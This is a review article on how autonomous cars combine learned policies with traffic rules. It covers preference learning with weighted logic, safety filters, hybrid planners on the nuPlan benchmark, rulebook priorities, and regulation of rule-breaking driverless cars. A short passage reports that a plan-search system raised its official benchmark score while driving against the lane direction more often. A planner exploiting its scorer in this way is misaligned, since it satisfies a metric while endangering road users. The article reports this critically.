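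On pairs held back from training, the learned weights predicted 77 percent of choices at the stop sign and 91 percent at the crossing. Two standard preference-learning methods predicted about 76 percent and 88 to 89 percent, so using the logic did not reduce accuracy and may have improved it slightly.

The methods differed mainly when one trajectory in each pair broke the rule. In a test with one participant's data, the standard methods ranked the lawful trajectory higher in only 40 and 31 percent of cases after training on lawful examples alone. Adding 50 unlawful examples raised these figures to 87 and 100 percent. The weighted formula scored 100 percent both times, which is mathematically guaranteed.

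### What the weights can and can't express

Fifty questions were a lot for the participants. In *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues therefore choose each question by how much they expect the answer to reveal about the weights. They tested the method in an immersive driving simulator, with a pedestrian crossing and an overtaking manoeuvre. The learned weights agreed with 94 percent of the answers used for training and 79 percent of the answers to new questions.

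Random sampling can also miss the best weights. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) solve for the best weights exactly. They discard the parts of the formula that can't affect the score and take logarithms, which turns products of weights into sums that standard optimisation software can handle. Their version also accepts demonstrations, so it could in principle learn from human trajectories, but they tested it on a robot navigation task and Formula 1 data rather than ordinary driving.

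Even the best weights may not match what someone wants. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two requirements joined by "and" and four lawful trajectories. The first trajectory has a large margin on one requirement and a tiny margin on the other, the last has the reverse, and the other two lie in between. Of the 24 possible rankings, the weights can produce only seven, none of which puts the first and last trajectories ahead of the two in between. The weights therefore couldn't represent a passenger who likes a car to go decisively or wait decisively but hates hesitation. Writing the same formula twice, joined by "or", makes all 24 rankings possible without changing its logical meaning.

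A more basic limitation for social norms is that the method learns only the participants' preferences for how an autonomous car should drive. Karagulle and colleagues cite research showing that people often want an autonomous car to drive differently from the way they do, so the participants' answers are better evidence of what they approve of than recordings of their own driving would be. But the method leaves out the pedestrian at the crossing and the driver behind, whose expectations make up much of what counts as normal driving.

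### The rolling stop

If most drivers roll slowly through a certain stop sign without fully stopping, a spiced policy would probably do the same, because the anchor favours rolling through and the reward doesn't penalise it.

A summed reward with a stop-sign rule would do better. If the demonstrator rolled through the stop sign with the throttle at 0.2, releasing the throttle lowers the imitation reward by only 0.04. A violation lowers the total reward by far more, even with dozens of rules in force. The sum fails where human driving differs greatly from what the law requires, as with the demonstrator who drives past a waiting pedestrian at nearly full throttle.

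With weighted logic, a full stop ranks above a rolling one even if every participant prefers to roll. The method treats those answers as impossible to satisfy and fits the weights to the rest. However, the guarantee covers only the ranking, and a car also needs a planner that finds a lawful trajectory and sensors that detect the sign. The weights also help little when every available trajectory breaks the rule. For example, because of the switch for standing still, rolling past the sign at 3 km/h and driving past it at 50 km/h both score minus infinity.

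## How can rules check a learned policy on the road?

A check between the policy and the car's controls can stop violations that training failed to prevent. It can be a filter that replaces forbidden actions, a scorer that ranks several plans, or a selector that switches between a rule-based and a learned planner.

Suppose a van has stopped in the car's lane on a two-lane street with a solid centre line. Both vehicles are 2 metres wide. To pass with half a metre to spare, the car has to move 2.5 metres left, over the line into the oncoming lane. Most people would wait for a gap in the traffic and then go round.

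### Replacing a forbidden action

Researchers call this kind of filtering *shielding*. At each step, the filter works out which actions the rules permit. The car carries out the policy's chosen action if it is permitted. Otherwise, the filter substitutes another action, such as the nearest permitted one, as in HAVA, or emergency braking. Manas and colleagues describe similar monitors that check whole trajectories and reject any that break a rule.

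A filter that forbids crossing solid lines will hold the car behind a stopped van until the van leaves. Manas and colleagues mention a framework with layers of exceptions, one of which lets a car cross the line with caution to pass a stalled vehicle. This exception gets the car moving, but the software then has to tell a stalled van from one waiting at a red light.

The filter also has to look far enough ahead, because an action can be harmless for the next tenth of a second and still leave the car unable to stop. Suppose a filter rejects any plan that would hit something within H seconds and then brakes at a rate b. At a steady speed v, the car is vH metres from the van when the filter first steps in, and it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. It therefore stops in time only if:

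v ≤ 2bH

With a two-second horizon and braking at 8 m/s², the highest safe speed is 32 m/s, or 115 km/h. On a wet road that allows braking at only 4 m/s², the highest safe speed is 58 km/h.

### What a filter guarantees

A filter can guarantee that the car never breaks the filter's rules, but only if perception and predictions are correct, the car responds to its controls as expected, and at least one permitted action always exists.

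If the sensors miss the van, driving straight on looks safe. Predictions can fail even when the sensors work. Software programmed to assume that every road user keeps its current speed and direction will predict that a stopped van stays where it is, and may approve a close pass just as the van pulls out. If the filter instead allows for everything the van might do, it may never let the car pass.

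The car can also run out of permitted actions. Suppose an oncoming vehicle appears when the car is halfway past the van. Carrying on risks a head-on collision, the van blocks the way back into the car's own lane, and stopping leaves the car in the wrong lane. To prevent this, the filter has to reject the manoeuvre at the start unless the car can safely finish or abandon it from every point.

Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, avoid this problem by making almost every rule breakable at a price. Their controller, developed at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, sorts rules into four tiers: safety, regulations, comfort and efficiency. It minimises a cost that includes:

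ρ₁s₁² + ρ₂s₂² + ρ₃s₃² + ρ₄s₄²

Here s₁ to s₄ are the sizes of the violations in each tier, and each weight ρ is far larger than the next. Only the physical limits on acceleration, steering and speed are absolute. Engineers can look up which rule the controller broke and by how much, but they have no guarantee that it will obey the rules. Because violations are squared, one a tenth the size adds only a hundredth of the penalty, so a large enough gain in comfort can outweigh a slight loss of safety.

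### Adding a filter after training

A filter can cause trouble if the policy never trained with it. Suppose a policy has learned to pass vans with 30 centimetres to spare, and engineers then add a filter that requires 50. The filter rejects the pass and brakes, and the car stops a metre behind the van, too close to steer round it. The policy was never in this position during training, because nothing stopped it from passing. It may keep proposing the same pass, which the filter will keep rejecting. This resembles compounding error, except that the filter, rather than the policy's own mistakes, puts the car in an unfamiliar situation.

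Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, found a related problem when they tested the same planners in the same scenes but changed how the simulated car turned a requested trajectory into movement. A planner's advantage from optimisation could become a disadvantage, because each new request depends on how the car carried out the earlier ones. A filter also changes what the car does with a policy's output, so it could plausibly have a similar effect.

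Training with the filter on avoids this mismatch, but the policy can come to rely on the filter and may then drive dangerously whenever it fails. This happens if the policy proposes a forbidden action and that proposal is given the reward for the safe action that replaced it, so the policy doesn't learn to avoid the forbidden one. Penalising forbidden proposals, as HAVA does, discourages this reliance.

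### PDM-Closed

The hybrids that follow all build on the rule-based planner PDM, or PDM-Closed in full. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, based it on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following the vehicle ahead:

acceleration = a [ 1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)² ]

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap ahead and s\* the gap the driver wants, which grows with speed. On an empty road, the last term vanishes and the car speeds up to v₀. Behind the van, the car slows to a stop at the minimum gap, typically about a metre, and stays there.

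At each step, PDM-Closed combines five target speeds, from 20 to 100 percent of the speed limit, with three positions in the lane: the centre and a metre to either side. This gives 15 proposals. The planner simulates each for four seconds, assuming that other road users keep their current velocity, and carries out the one with the highest score. Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*, give the structure of the score:

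(no collision × stays on the road × makes progress) × weighted sum of (time to collision, direction, speed limit, progress, comfort)

A zero in the first bracket makes the whole score zero, however comfortable the ride.

None of the 15 proposals gets the car past the van, because the car has to move 2.5 metres sideways and PDM-Closed moves it by at most one metre. Dauner and colleagues explain that the planner makes no lane changes because attempts often led to collisions while the car was between lanes, which nuPlan penalises heavily. The planner also chooses its route along the lanes at the start of a run and never updates it. Engineers can get round these limits by adding a learned planner's trajectories to the 15 proposals and ranking them all with the same scorer.

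### Handing over when every proposal scores zero

Distelzweig and colleagues use a learned policy as a backup. In their hybrid, PDM+PPO, PDM-Closed drives as long as at least one of its 15 proposals scores above zero. Once the car is stuck behind the van, all the proposals score zero for lack of progress, and a policy trained through self-play with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) takes over. The hybrid simulates each of the policy's eight most likely actions for one second and carries out the best.

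The table gives scores out of 100. Val14 is a set of 1,118 mostly ordinary nuPlan scenarios, and interPlan adds obstacles and other difficulties to 80 more.

| Test | PDM-Closed | Learned policy | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded scenes, IDM traffic | 24 | 45 | 57 |
| Crowded scenes, replayed drivers | 21 | 37 | 52 |
| Crowded scenes, cautious traffic | 8 | 40 | 39 |
| Random scenes, IDM traffic | 64 | 58 | 69 |
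| Val14 | 92.1 | 67.2 | 92.5 |
| interPlan | 41.7 | 42.1 | 43.2 |

The hybrid did much better than its parts in most of Distelzweig and colleagues' own tests but hardly better than PDM-Closed on the two older benchmarks. One reason may be that nuPlan's simulator was too slow for the one-second simulations, so the hybrid took the policy's most likely action there instead. Another is that, in their own tests, the hybrid ranks the eight actions with the same formula the benchmark uses for grading. The learned policy alone doesn't use that formula, so some of the gain may come from the scorer rather than the combination.

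The learned policy takes over when the rule-based planner has found no acceptable plan. In crowded scenes with replayed drivers, the hybrid caused a collision in 11.5 percent of runs, compared with 3.1 percent for PDM-Closed and 21.2 percent for the learned policy alone. The benchmark has no traffic lights or stop signs yet, so it can't test whether the policy would obey them after a handover.

*SAH-Drive* (Fan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) switches planners earlier. It grades the best plan from PDM-Closed and the best from a learned planner as excellent, ordinary or poor. If only one plan is poor, the other planner drives. If both are poor, the learned planner drives because it may find a way out. Otherwise, the choice depends on a running record of recent scores. In one example, the car comes up behind an illegally parked vehicle, switches to the learned planner to go around it, and then switches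 back.

In the ten interPlan scenes that involve overtaking a parked vehicle, SAH-Drive scored 78 and PDM-Closed scored 9. SAH-Drive did slightly worse in ordinary traffic, scoring 90 on Val14 against PDM-Closed's 92. The switching added little on interPlan, where the full system scored 64 and a version that used only the learned planner scored 62. SAH-Drive can also take up to a second to plan a single step, while PDM-Closed takes about a tenth of a second.

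### Mosaic

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) runs two planners at every step, PDM-Closed and FlowDrive\*, a learned planner with some rule-based post-processing. An arbitration graph, a fixed structure of components and selection rules, determines which plan the car follows. A verifier first rejects any plan that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds. A scorer then picks the better of the remaining plans, so engineers can trace every choice to a score or a rejection. If no plan remains, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

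The score is the product of a safety factor, a progress factor and a weighted average of time to collision (weight 7), progress (weight 5) and comfort (weight 2). Suppose stopping behind the van covers 10 percent of the usual distance and passing it covers 80 percent. Suppose also that all plans get full marks for time to collision and comfort.

| Plan | Safety factor | Progress factor | Weighted average | Score |
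|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the van | 1 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Pass, with a short stretch in the oncoming lane | 0.5 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| Pass, with a long stretch in the oncoming lane | 0 | 1 | 0.93 | 0 |

The safety factor falls in steps, from 1 to 0.5 to 0, as the distance driven against the traffic grows. The car might therefore pass a short van but wait behind a long lorry, even on an empty road.

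Le Large and colleagues tested several versions of their system on Val14 in IDM traffic to find out what each component contributed. A scenario scores zero if it includes a serious failure, such as an at-fault collision.

| Version | Score | At-fault collisions | Scenarios scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, original | 92.2 | 25 | 35 |
| FlowDrive\*, original | 93.0 | 25 | 32 |
| Both planners, no verifier | 92.8 | 40 | 38 |
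| PDM-Closed with the new verifier | 92.4 | 17 | 28 |
| FlowDrive\* with the new verifier | 93.4 | 15 | 23 |
| Mosaic: both planners and the verifier | 94.2 | 16 | 17 |

The verifier accounts for the drop in collisions, since either planner with the verifier avoided them about as well as both planners together. It is stricter than the planners' original checks, which worked only below 5 m/s and braked half as hard. Combining the planners mainly reduced other failures, because one often had a usable plan when the other didn't. Both failed verification at once in only 0.12 percent of time steps.

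Le Large and colleagues inspected the 16 remaining collisions. They attribute ten to the benchmark, for example because a run began just before an unavoidable crash, and two to mistakes in assigning fault. The other four came from noisy perception and from the assumption that other road users keep their current velocity, both expected weaknesses in a filter. The emergency stop is also a weak point because it doesn't have to pass verification. If the verifier rejected both plans halfway past the van, the car would stop in the oncoming lane.

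### Is a learned planner needed to pass a van?

Ghosh and colleagues' rule-based planner, RAD, extends PDM-Closed by allowing lane changes and searching for routes again at every step. When something blocks the road, it also reduces the penalties for driving against traffic and leaving the drivable area. RAD-LAD adds plans from LAD, a planner built on a small language model.

| Planner | Design | interPlan score |
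|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules, no lane changes | 42 |
| PDM+PPO | Learned policy takes over at zero | 43 |
| Mosaic | Verifier and scorer choose between two planners | 54 |
| SAH-Drive | Switches according to recent scores | 64 |
| RAD | Rules with lane changes | 72 |
| RAD-LAD | RAD's proposals plus a learned plan | 74 |

RAD beat the other hybrids without using a learned planner, while LAD on its own scored only 40. Much of the hybrids' gain on interPlan may therefore come from being able to leave the lane, which PDM-Closed can't do. RAD still uses some human data, since some of its proposals are typical manoeuvres taken from recorded drives. InterPlan has only ten scenes of each type, so a few lucky runs can change the results noticeably. Mosaic scored 30 in scenes with crashed cars, where both of its planners scored zero, but three or four successful runs could explain that.

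### Does nuPlan favour rules?

Le Large and colleagues observe that learned planners do substantially better on nuPlan once they have a rule-based component. These are the Val14 scores for two of them:

| Planner | Replayed traffic, alone | With rules | IDM traffic, alone | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 94.3 | 82.4 | 92.9 |
| FlowDrive | 91.2 | 94.8 | 85.4 | 93.0 |

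Rules may raise a learned policy's benchmark score by catching mistakes, but the benchmark could also favour them. PDM-Closed and Mosaic both score plans on criteria that follow those of the nuPlan benchmark, so adding such a scorer means choosing plans by something close to the benchmark's grading criteria.

A high score then shows little about anything the score doesn't measure. NAVSIM, a related benchmark, grades four-second plans with a score named after the same planner, and its original version gives no weight to driving direction. Zhu and colleagues compared 42 pairs of similar plans. In each pair, one plan ran against the lane's direction, for 8.8 metres on average, yet the mean scores differed by 0.00002. They also examined TOAD, a system that searches for high-scoring plans while the car drives. As the search raised the official score, the top-scoring plans complied less with driving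 direction. A car with such a scorer could stay on the wrong side of the road long after passing the van without losing a point.

The simulated traffic may also exaggerate the benefit of the rules. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) warn in *Towards learning-based planning*, the nuPlan paper, that nuPlan's reactive traffic uses a version of IDM, which may give IDM-based planners an unfair advantage. Rules raised Val14 scores about twice as much in IDM traffic as in replayed traffic, which is consistent with this warning.

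Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, tested the idea more directly by replacing the IDM vehicles nearest the car with a model that had learned from recorded traffic. These are the scores on a set of difficult scenarios:

| Driver | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 68.8 | 75.7 |
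| Recorded human driver | 68.8 | 85.9 |

The ranking reversed, and the human driver's score became much more believable. PDM-Closed had already done poorly on these scenarios, but that doesn't explain why its score fell further when only the traffic changed. On randomly chosen scenarios, PDM-Closed stayed ahead of Diffusion Planner, though its lead shrank from 8 points to 2. Hajieghrary and colleagues cite another 2025 study, by Hagedorn and colleagues, that also found IDM traffic makes planners look better than they are.

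Learned traffic isn't neutral either, because it imitates the same kind of recordings that the learned planners trained on. Peng and colleagues also didn't test the hybrids that use rules to rank learned plans. PDM-Hybrid is mostly PDM-Closed with a learned adjustment, so its result doesn't show how much of Diffusion Planner's ten-point gain would remain in more realistic traffic.

Part of the advantage of rules on nuPlan is therefore probably an artefact. GIGAFLOW, which learned by self-play, scored 93.8 on Val14 in IDM traffic, close to Mosaic's 94.2, so a high score doesn't require a rule-based component. But Mosaic's verifier cut at-fault collisions from 40 to 16, which would be valuable under any scoring scheme.

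### From research to deployed cars

These results come from simulation, and companies' research papers don't necessarily describe the software in their vehicles. Hajieghrary and colleagues state that their controller is a prototype, is not formally safe, isn't part of any production system, and doesn't reflect the safety architecture of Torc's trucks. It replans every 100 milliseconds and usually finds a solution in 28 milliseconds, but the slowest took 104 milliseconds, so it can miss its deadline even in simulation.

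Waymo's cars sent confirmation requests during the San Francisco power cut. These requests are an example of a check on cars in service, but it isn't clear from Waymo's account whether a written rule or a learned model triggered them.

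## What should the car do when rules and human practice conflict?

Filters and scorers can enforce rules, but someone first has to decide which rule the car should break when it can't follow them all, and what it should do when nobody around it is obeying them. Suppose all the traffic is doing 56 km/h on a road with a limit of 50, or the car is again stuck behind the stopped van at the solid centre line, this time with no oncoming traffic.

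In the speeding traffic, custom conflicts with law. The car can easily stay at 50, but it will hold up the drivers behind it, and some of them may overtake. Keeping to the limit is mostly safer, because a car at 56 carries 25 percent more kinetic energy than one at 50. Behind the van, obeying the law holds the car up, and human drivers would usually cross the line. Crossing on a clear road endangers hardly anybody, and some laws already allow it. Britain's Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear.

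If the car comes round a bend too fast to stop behind the van, the law conflicts with safety instead. Hardly anyone would want the car to hit the van to avoid crossing a painted line.

### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed a format for writing down such decisions. The software at nuTonomy, the self-driving car company where they worked, had about 15 rules at the time. They estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

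A rule in a rulebook is a function that gives each trajectory a violation score, which is zero if the car complies fully and grows with the violation. The trajectory includes other road users' movements, so a rule can also measure collisions. For a 45 km/h limit, Censi and colleagues suggest using either the time the car spends above the limit, or that time multiplied by the most the car exceeds the limit. A car that spends ten seconds over the limit and peaks at 50 km/h scores 10 on the first measure and 50 on the second. A car that spends four seconds over the limit and peaks at 60 km/h scores 4 and 60, so which car did worse depends on the measure.

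A rulebook also puts the rules in a partial order of priority. One rule may rank above another or level with it, or the designers may leave the two unranked. The order of the rules then determines an order of trajectories:

x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x violates more than y, x violates some higher-ranked rule less than y

HAVA does not specify what the car should do when the written rules permit no action. A rulebook can still rank the bad options, because no trajectory in a rulebook counts as infeasible.

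### Four ways past an obstacle

Censi and colleagues describe a car with an obstacle in its lane. It can stop (a), squeeze past inside the lane (b), or cross the lane boundary to leave more room, taking a shorter path (c) or a longer one (d). A 1 means the trajectory violates the rule.

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
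| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | second longest |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

The blockage rule has the highest priority and path length the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance rank between them, and neither has priority over the other.

Options b and c are better than a because they avoid the blockage, and c is better than d because it is shorter and otherwise the same. But b and c are not comparable, because one violates clearance, the other violates lane keeping, and no higher rule separates them. The planner can therefore choose either.

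Adding one priority settles the choice. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a, and the car squeezes past. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, the order is c, d, b, a, and the car crosses the boundary. Censi and colleagues ran both versions on their research car's planner, and the planned paths differed in this way. They also prove that adding a priority never reverses a ranking already in the rulebook. A national authority could therefore set a few priorities and let cities or manufacturers add the rest.

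The stopped van leaves too little room in the lane for trajectory b. Of the other three, c is the best under either version, so the car crosses the line. A full rulebook would put a collision rule at the top, so the car would wait while another vehicle was coming.

Priorities near the top can be more controversial. In another experiment, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h). Both were moving slowly towards it, one in its own lane and one in the oncoming lane. The experiment limited braking to 3.5 m/s², so the car couldn't stop in time. With a single collision rule based on impact speed, it swerved and hit the vehicle in the oncoming lane, because swerving gave it more distance to slow down. Censi and colleagues then ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those that would be someone else's. With this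 ranking, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way, which made the crash harder but left the car's owner in a better legal position.

### Can bad data make a rulebook unsafe?

Rulebooks can also combine written rules with learned norms. Censi and colleagues suggest learning thresholds such as the minimum clearance from recorded driving, so that the car adapts to local custom while the safety rules keep the highest priority. They state that the system can then adapt "without ever compromising safety, not even with adversarial data", meaning data chosen to mislead it.

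This is true in a narrow sense. A rule at the bottom of the order only affects the choice between trajectories that tie on the rules above it, so no clearance threshold could make the car choose a predicted collision over a predicted miss.

But the clearance threshold is itself a safety margin. The car could learn from bad data to leave a cyclist 10 cm instead of 50. This wouldn't violate the collision rule, because the planner would still predict a miss. If errors in the predicted gap are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 cm, though, the chance of hitting the cyclist would rise from about 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 4. Too large a threshold can also do harm. If the car learned to leave ten metres, and clearance ranked above lane keeping, it would swing out around every parked vehicle as far as the collision rule allowed.

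The claim would be more convincing if the top rules included a fixed minimum clearance and learning could only increase it. The safety rules, like a filter, also depend on correct predictions, so ranking them highly wouldn't help if the model that predicts the cyclist's path had learned from the same bad data.

### Strict priority and weighted sums

If designers rank every rule, trajectories follow a *lexicographic* order, like words in a dictionary. The most important rule decides, and the next one matters only if there is a tie. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) compares five trajectories near a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding a collision ranks first, making progress second and staying in the lane third. The last three columns show weighted sums of the violations, each with different weights, listed in the same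 order as the rules.

| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Weights 1, 1, 1 | Weights 10, 1, 5 | Weights 32, 4, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Passes, fails to return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 6 |
| Passes fastest, fails to return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 16 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane, makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 14 | 48 |

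With equal weights, colliding scores no worse than staying in the lane. With weights of 10, 1 and 5, colliding scores better than passing fastest and failing to return (14 against 16). Only the weights in the last column produce the intended order.

Those last weights come from Halder and colleagues' method, which calculates them rather than finding them by trial and error. The method sorts violations of each rule into a limited number of levels, here one for collisions, six for progress and three for the lane. Each level of lost progress adds 4 to the penalty because the lane rule can add at most 3. A collision adds 32 because the other two rules together can add at most 27.

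The levels also reduce a weakness of strict priority, similar to a problem Neufeld and colleagues dealt with in *Pac-Man*. Suppose two trajectories have violations of (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2), with the more important rule first. Under strict priority, the car picks the first trajectory because its violation of the more important rule is 0.001 smaller, even though it does far worse on the other rule. If 3.005 and 3.006 fall in the same level, the choice depends on the less important rule instead. Halder and colleagues suggest that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h might count as equivalent, while 10 km/h is much worse. But in their definition, only perfect compliance counts as level zero. Exceeding the limit by 0.01 km/h is therefore still a whole level worse than obeying it, and the car would accept any violation of the less important rules to avoid that.

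*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler version in which each rule's weight counts only if the car satisfies that rule. Each weight is slightly more than twice the next. With three rules the weights are about 8.1, 4.0 and 2.0, so satisfying the top rule is worth more than satisfying the other two combined. The size of a violation only breaks ties. With 200 separately ranked rules, the largest weight would be about 10⁶⁰ times the smallest, and ordinary computer arithmetic would round the small ones away. Censi and colleagues expected to sort their 200 rules into about a dozen priority groups, which would reduce the ratio to about 2,000.

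Halder and colleagues tested their planner with 12 rules on 1,750 simulated scenarios. It took 0.38 seconds on average to find a plan, while a standard method that optimises one rule after another took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51 percent of the scenarios. However, 0.38 seconds is longer than the 0.2 seconds the simulated car drives before it needs a new plan, and they have not tested the planner on a real road yet. They intend it for situations where no trajectory follows every rule, and recommend that a safety operator or an automated check approve each deliberate violation. Waymo's backlog of confirmation requests in San Francisco suggests that relying on people for this could be a problem.

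The car would also treat the van differently in Halder and colleagues' worked example than in their 12-rule test. In the example, progress ranks above lane keeping, so the car passes. In the test, lane keeping ranks sixth and keeping to the schedule last, so the car would apparently wait. The speed limit also ranks above keeping up with traffic, so the car would stay at 50 among drivers doing 56. The method can enforce either order but provides no basis for choosing between them.

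### Who should set the order?

One option is to have the car obey traffic law strictly and leave lawmakers to resolve conflicts between the law and human practice. Compliance is easier to check than good judgment, and requiring it prevents manufacturers from deciding which laws matter. If a manufacturer programmed its cars to speed, that choice would apply to a whole fleet rather than to one driver's car.

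The main objection to always following the written rules is that lawmakers can't foresee every situation. *Norms and Value Based Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2017) gives the example of bollards that keep vehicles out of a park. The bollards protect people in the park, but they also block the ambulance when someone there has a heart attack. A filter that removes every forbidden action has the same weakness.

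Bench-Capon and Modgil argue that a machine should be able to break a norm when following it would defeat the values behind it. Their main example resembles the van. Driving on the correct side of the road promotes safety and progress, but a driver who meets an obstacle may have to choose between them. Carrying on or merely slowing down would hit the obstacle, which leaves three options:

| Action | Oncoming driver keeps going | Oncoming driver stops | Nobody is coming |
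|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Driver loses progress | Driver loses progress | Driver loses progress |
| Change lanes | Head-on collision | Oncoming driver loses progress | No loss |
| Mount the pavement | May hit pedestrians | May hit pedestrians | May hit pedestrians |

When an obstacle blocks the lane, most people would stop if someone is coming. If nobody is, changing lanes is the best option, although it breaks the norm. The driver can use the same reasoning to choose how to break the norm. Mounting the pavement would also get past the obstacle, but it could hurt someone.

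This argument is much weaker for the speeding traffic. When the road is clear, waiting behind the van does nothing for safety, so the rule against crossing the line isn't serving its purpose. The speed limit still is, because driving at 56 instead of 50 would save the car's passengers a little time but mean a harder impact for anyone it hit.

The case for matching traffic therefore has to be that a slower car causes more danger than it prevents. This is possible, since a car that moves with the traffic is easier to predict and gives other drivers less reason to overtake. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a UK Department for Transport consultation paper, mentions a respondent who warned that overly cautious automated cars might make human drivers more aggressive. But the case still needs evidence that a slower car is more dangerous on the road in question, and the fact that most people speed isn't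 evidence of that.

Bench-Capon and Modgil have a related objection to learning norms from data. Such norms get their authority from the number of examples behind them, and the methods find common rules but miss the exceptional cases where a rule should give way. They would rather derive the ranking of values from court decisions, where one case can settle a question, or from fables, which usually have a clear moral. This might work for broad priorities, but courts seldom have to decide how much room to leave a parked car, and recorded driving is a better source for that.

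Justified violation also has risks. The car can misjudge the situation, and its decision depends on how it ranks values. If it ranked its own progress high enough, it could justify pulling out and relying on the oncoming driver to stop. Bench-Capon and Modgil accept that morality may allow several rankings and even think some variety could be welcome, but on the road it would make cars harder to predict.

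Custom also varies by place, and recordings from one city reflect its local habits. Censi and colleagues mention the "Massachusetts left", in which a driver turns left across oncoming traffic just as the light turns green. Boston drivers may be ready for it, but a car that learned it there would alarm people in most other places. Censi and colleagues propose a base rulebook with regional additions, which would let designers keep the habit out of other cities, though they would still have to decide whether the car should do it in Boston.

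Some priorities could be left to passengers. In AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), Rakow and colleagues propose that designers specify which values take priority in which situations, and when the car should refer a decision to its passenger or fleet operator. Their example is whether to save energy or arrive on time. A passenger can reasonably decide that, but someone who is late for a meeting shouldn't decide how much risk a cyclist bears.

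Censi and colleagues want national or global regulations, developed after public debate, to set the rules and priorities for safety and liability. They think engineers shouldn't choose the most important priorities, but would leave manufacturers free to decide the rest.

### What regulators have decided

Tesla deliberately programmed a common illegal habit, the rolling stop, into some of its cars. Software released in October 2020 let them roll through all-way stops, junctions where every driver has to stop, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), a car could do this only if the driver had enabled the function, the car was approaching at less than 5.6 mph, visibility was good, no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists were nearby, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

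These conditions resemble an attempt at justified violation, since a full stop at such a junction seems to protect nobody. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that Tesla knew of no crashes and that its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that there were "no safety issues". After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla still recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the function, on the grounds that entering the junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision. The recall was formally voluntary, so it produced no ruling on whether a cautious rolling stop is dangerous. The report states that the function will stay disabled in all later software releases.

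Speeding has caused similar trouble. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars, partly because their software didn't always follow speed limits, according to Fortune (2023).

In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules that include a procedure for individual violations by driverless cars (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The state introduced the procedure to close a gap in how the law treats these cars. The Miami Herald describes a Waymo that made an illegal U-turn in front of police officers in San Bruno.

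Since 1 July 2026, a California officer who sees an autonomous vehicle commit an apparent traffic violation has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. According to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the company must forward the notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the department then investigates and can restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if the company can't fix the problem.

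The department's memo makes no exception for cars that match the surrounding traffic, so customary speeding is probably a bigger risk for a company than for a person. An officer may ignore one driver who is slightly over the limit, but a fleet programmed to drive that way could receive notices across the state.

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) tolerates some violations, but its main part was not yet in force in June 2026. It requires a self-driving car to be able to travel "safely and legally", and defines "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The government can still suspend or withdraw a car's authorisation over a single infraction, though it doesn't have to. A car designed to drive at 56 whenever the traffic does would be unlikely to meet the low-risk standard.

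The Act also requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Courts already apply this benchmark to people. In its June 2026 draft, the Department for Transport describes it as higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes distracted and drunk drivers, so matching average traffic would not be enough. A draft United Nations regulation has almost the same standard and, if adopted, was expected to take effect in early 2027.

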